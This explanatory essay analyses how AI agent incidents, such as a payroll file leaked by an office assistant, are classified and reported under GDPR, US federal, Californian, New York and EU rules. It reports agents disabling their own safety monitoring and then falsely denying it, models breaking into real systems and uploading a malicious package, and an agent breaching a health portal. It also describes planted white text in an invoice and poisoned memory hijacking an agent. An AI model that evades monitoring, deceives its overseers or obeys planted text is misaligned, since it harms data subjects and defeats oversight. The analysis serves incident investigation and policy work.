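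The officer does not need to know the cause within 72 hours, because the GDPR lets her supply information in phases. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to extend that deadline to 96 hours and limit notification to higher-risk breaches. The proposal was still before Parliament in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. If it passes, the company might no longer have to tell the authority about the email to the consultant, but it would still have to report the one to the stranger.

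### "Without lawful authority"

Suppose instead that the finance department belongs to a US federal agency. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, an event is an incident if it endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or if it violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

The first branch does not specify whose authority counts. If the account's authority counted, the email to the stranger would be lawful because the assistant used the manager's valid access, but so would a thief's use of a stolen password. It makes more sense to ask whether the person directing the action had authority, and the stranger had none.

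Nobody directed the assistant to write to the pension consultant. In its filing to NIST, Anthropic treated such cases as a gap in the standard definition, because the agent is using access it was given. That argument omits the definition's second branch, which covers policy violations. If the agency has a policy against emailing personal data to outsiders, the email is an incident regardless of who had authority. The gap is therefore narrower than Anthropic suggests, although a policy written only for "employees" may not cover a program.

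The gap is wider under a second federal definition, in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 6*, which includes the phrase about lawful authority but doesn't cover policy violations. The stranger's email would count under this definition, but the consultant's might not. The new "SI control incident" category gives the opposite result because it excludes anything an injection causes.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

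Laws written for the most advanced AI models set a much higher bar. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of the following:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
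- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

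The payroll leak falls far short of this, whatever caused it. To reach $1 billion, it would have to cost each of the 240 employees about $4.2 million. Both laws also place the reporting duty on the model's developer, so the employer would not have to file a report.

The cause could matter in a much larger disaster. One item on the list is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be theft if a human had committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A departing manager who directs every step is supervising the agent. A stranger who plants a few lines and waits has intervened, but it is debatable whether he has supervised anything. A hijacked agent's conduct also might not count as theft, because a human clerk who sent a file believing a forged request would not be a thief.

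Whether a hijacking counts as "loss of control" is even less certain, because neither law defines the term. Suppose planted text made a hospital's agent change a prescription and a patient died. In the International AI Safety Report's strict sense, this would not be loss of control if the hospital could still switch the agent off. An official who wanted early warning of dangerous failures might prefer a broader reading.

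A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the limit is 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. In both states, developers fill in a form with the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether they were using the model internally, but the form has no separate question about the cause.

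### Loss of control in the European code

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list does not name hijacking. Hijacking fits poorly under loss of control for the same reason the hospital's agent did, though a developer might examine it among the other risks to safety and fundamental rights that the code covers.

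That label matters before an incident, but the deadline for reporting one depends on the harm it causes. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives limits of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists a 15-day limit for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

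The 15-day category could include a data leak, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. A leak of 240 people's details is probably too small, but a leak of ten million people's might qualify. The developer might have 15 days to report such a leak if the agent caused it by itself, but only five if planted text caused it, because the leak might then count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

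The code also requires more detail about causes than the American laws do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis among the required details. The developer must update its report every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Three incidents from 2026

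In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. The article presents the agent as the intruder, which suggests autonomous misbehaviour, but a journalist could describe a hijacked agent the same way. This classification should therefore stay provisional until it is clear what the agent had read.

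Lawful authority, at least, is simple here. The payroll assistant used access the employer had given it, while OpenAI presumably had no right to let anyone into the Australian portal.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission and that one then falsely denied what it had done. On this account, no outsider had planted instructions, so the cases are autonomous misbehaviour. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

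These cases come closest to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, which requires no death or injury. The agent's false denial was deceptive, but the clause requires that the agent use deception to subvert the monitoring, and this agent made its denial only after it had acted. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute if the agents were merely too persistent. The clause has no exception for a model that deceives its developer on a stranger's instructions, so a hijacking could also qualify.

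Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

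In this case someone had asked for an attack, but only on simulated targets. The false information the models received came from testers who were entitled to instruct them and had made a mistake. This is autonomous misbehaviour with a human error behind it, and Anthropic's explanation does not involve planted text. In the separate British test of Mythos 5, the agent wrote the planted text itself.

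It is hard to find a confirmed hijacking of a working agent with a known victim and a published account of what the agent had read. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and there is no clear evidence that the website demanding a "licence fee" ever collected one from a real agent. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its list of threats came from research and testing, not observed incidents, and that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware.

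The imbalance may exist partly because AI developers can examine their own agents in detail, and some publish what they find, while a company whose assistant has leaked a file may have only one log entry.

### What an investigator needs

To tell the three causes apart, the security officer would have to reconstruct what the model was working from when it called the email tool.

| Evidence | Departing manager | Pension consultant | Invoice |
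|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Send the salary file | Clear up the pension deductions | List the unpaid invoices |
| Other text the agent read | Nothing that asks for the file | An old thread that mentions the consultant | White text that asks for the file |
| Origin of that text | Not relevant | Correspondence with a known contact | An invoice from an unknown supplier |
| Earlier tool calls | Opens the payroll file | Searches old mail, then opens the payroll file | Opens the invoice, then the payroll file |

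She needs the text exactly as the model received it, because the lines of white text would not be visible on a printed copy of the invoice. She also needs the origin of each passage, because a log that labels everything "tool result" would not show whether a sentence came from the auditor or from a stranger.

Each entry in the agent's memory also needs a date and a source. Anthropic points out that by the time an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the filters have long since cleared the original text. The action then looks like normal reasoning from information the agent already treats as trusted.

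In *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs that record how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it considered, each tool call and any messages between agents. He argues that a log of only the final outputs doesn't show the chain of causes behind them. He finds that the detailed logs he recommends are largely missing from consumer products, but he sees no technical barrier to adding them. The agent's written plans still need to be checked against its tool calls, since an agent can give a false account of what it did.

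Such a log would contain another copy of the payroll data. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Deleting logs after a week would comply with this but could destroy the only trace of a memory planted a month earlier.

Even a perfect log shows what the agent read but not which part led it to send the file. The investigator could replay the session with the white text removed, much as Jia and colleagues replayed their test episodes. If the agent sends the file only when the text is there, the text is very probably the cause. She would need many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If 20 runs without the text produced no leak, the true leak rate without it could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. She would also need the same version of the model, which the vendor may have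 replaced by then.

### Two ways to get the cause wrong

If the company mistakes a hijacking for a rogue AI, it may replace the assistant and leave the invoice in the mailbox, where the next assistant can read it. Nobody looks for the stranger who sent the invoice and can send it to other companies too. Riggs and colleagues found that respondents to NIST listed information-sharing among the things government could help with, but a report that an agent "misbehaved" would give other companies nothing to search for. It would also make models seem more likely to act harmfully on their own than they are.

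The opposite mistake, excusing misbehaviour as an injection, is tempting because almost every office agent has read something an outsider wrote. A developer whose model sent the file unprompted has a reason to blame an attacker. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as softening liability, since developers who report an incident can point to what third parties controlled. That is a fair defence if there was an attacker, but the developer should have to produce the planted text and show that it affected the agent's behaviour.

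Users may also have a reason to blame an injection. The departing manager could set up an email address in a supplier's name, send herself an invoice containing white text and ask the agent for a list of unpaid bills. The log would look the same as in the invoice case, and a replay would correctly show that the white text caused the leak. Investigators could identify this as user misuse only by tracing the email's origin.

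When the evidence is missing, the officer should record that the cause is unknown. None of the reporting rules above requires her to choose a cause on the first day.

### Who may owe compensation

The stranger is the easiest person to hold liable, but the company may never find out who he is, so he is probably also the hardest to collect from. The departing manager is in a similar legal position but has a known address. The manager who only wanted a list of invoices did nothing wrong, unless perhaps she approved the email without reading it. Mallah wants every action by an agent to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. The email would be traceable to her account, although she is not to blame for it.

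The employees are more likely to claim against their employer. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial or other damage from the organisation that decided why and how to process their data. The damage must result from a violation of the regulation, so the leak alone is not enough. The employees could argue that the employer's security was not appropriate to the risk. The employer would then have to prove that its security was appropriate, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

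The employer can also escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event. In the invoice case, it would blame the stranger. The employees could reply that the employer had given an assistant that read strangers' mail access to the payroll file and let it email anyone, although the danger was well known. The same reply, without the point about strangers' mail, works for the email to the consultant. For this claim, the employer's safeguards may therefore matter more than the cause of the leak.

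The vendor's position is less certain. If it runs the assistant on its own servers, it is probably a "processor", a company that handles data on another's behalf. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or acted outside the employer's lawful instructions. The employer never told the assistant to obey the white text or to write to the consultant, so on a literal reading the vendor acted outside its instructions both times. The vendor would reply that it provided the service as agreed and that the employer chose the tools. Lawmakers wrote this rule in 2016, before processors offered software that chose its own steps, and it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

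If the employer and the vendor are both liable, each owes the employees the full amount, so the employees do not have to establish who acted. Whichever of the two pays can recover part of the amount from the other, according to their shares of responsibility. They may then have to argue about who acted, and whether the leak was a hijacking or a failure of the model could decide how much each ends up paying.

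If an employer instead runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer never handles the payroll data and is not a processor. The employees would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability. The developer could argue that a weakness shared by every model does not make its model defective. The employees could answer that a developer who knew of the weakness should not have offered the model for reading mail from strangers. New York's RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.
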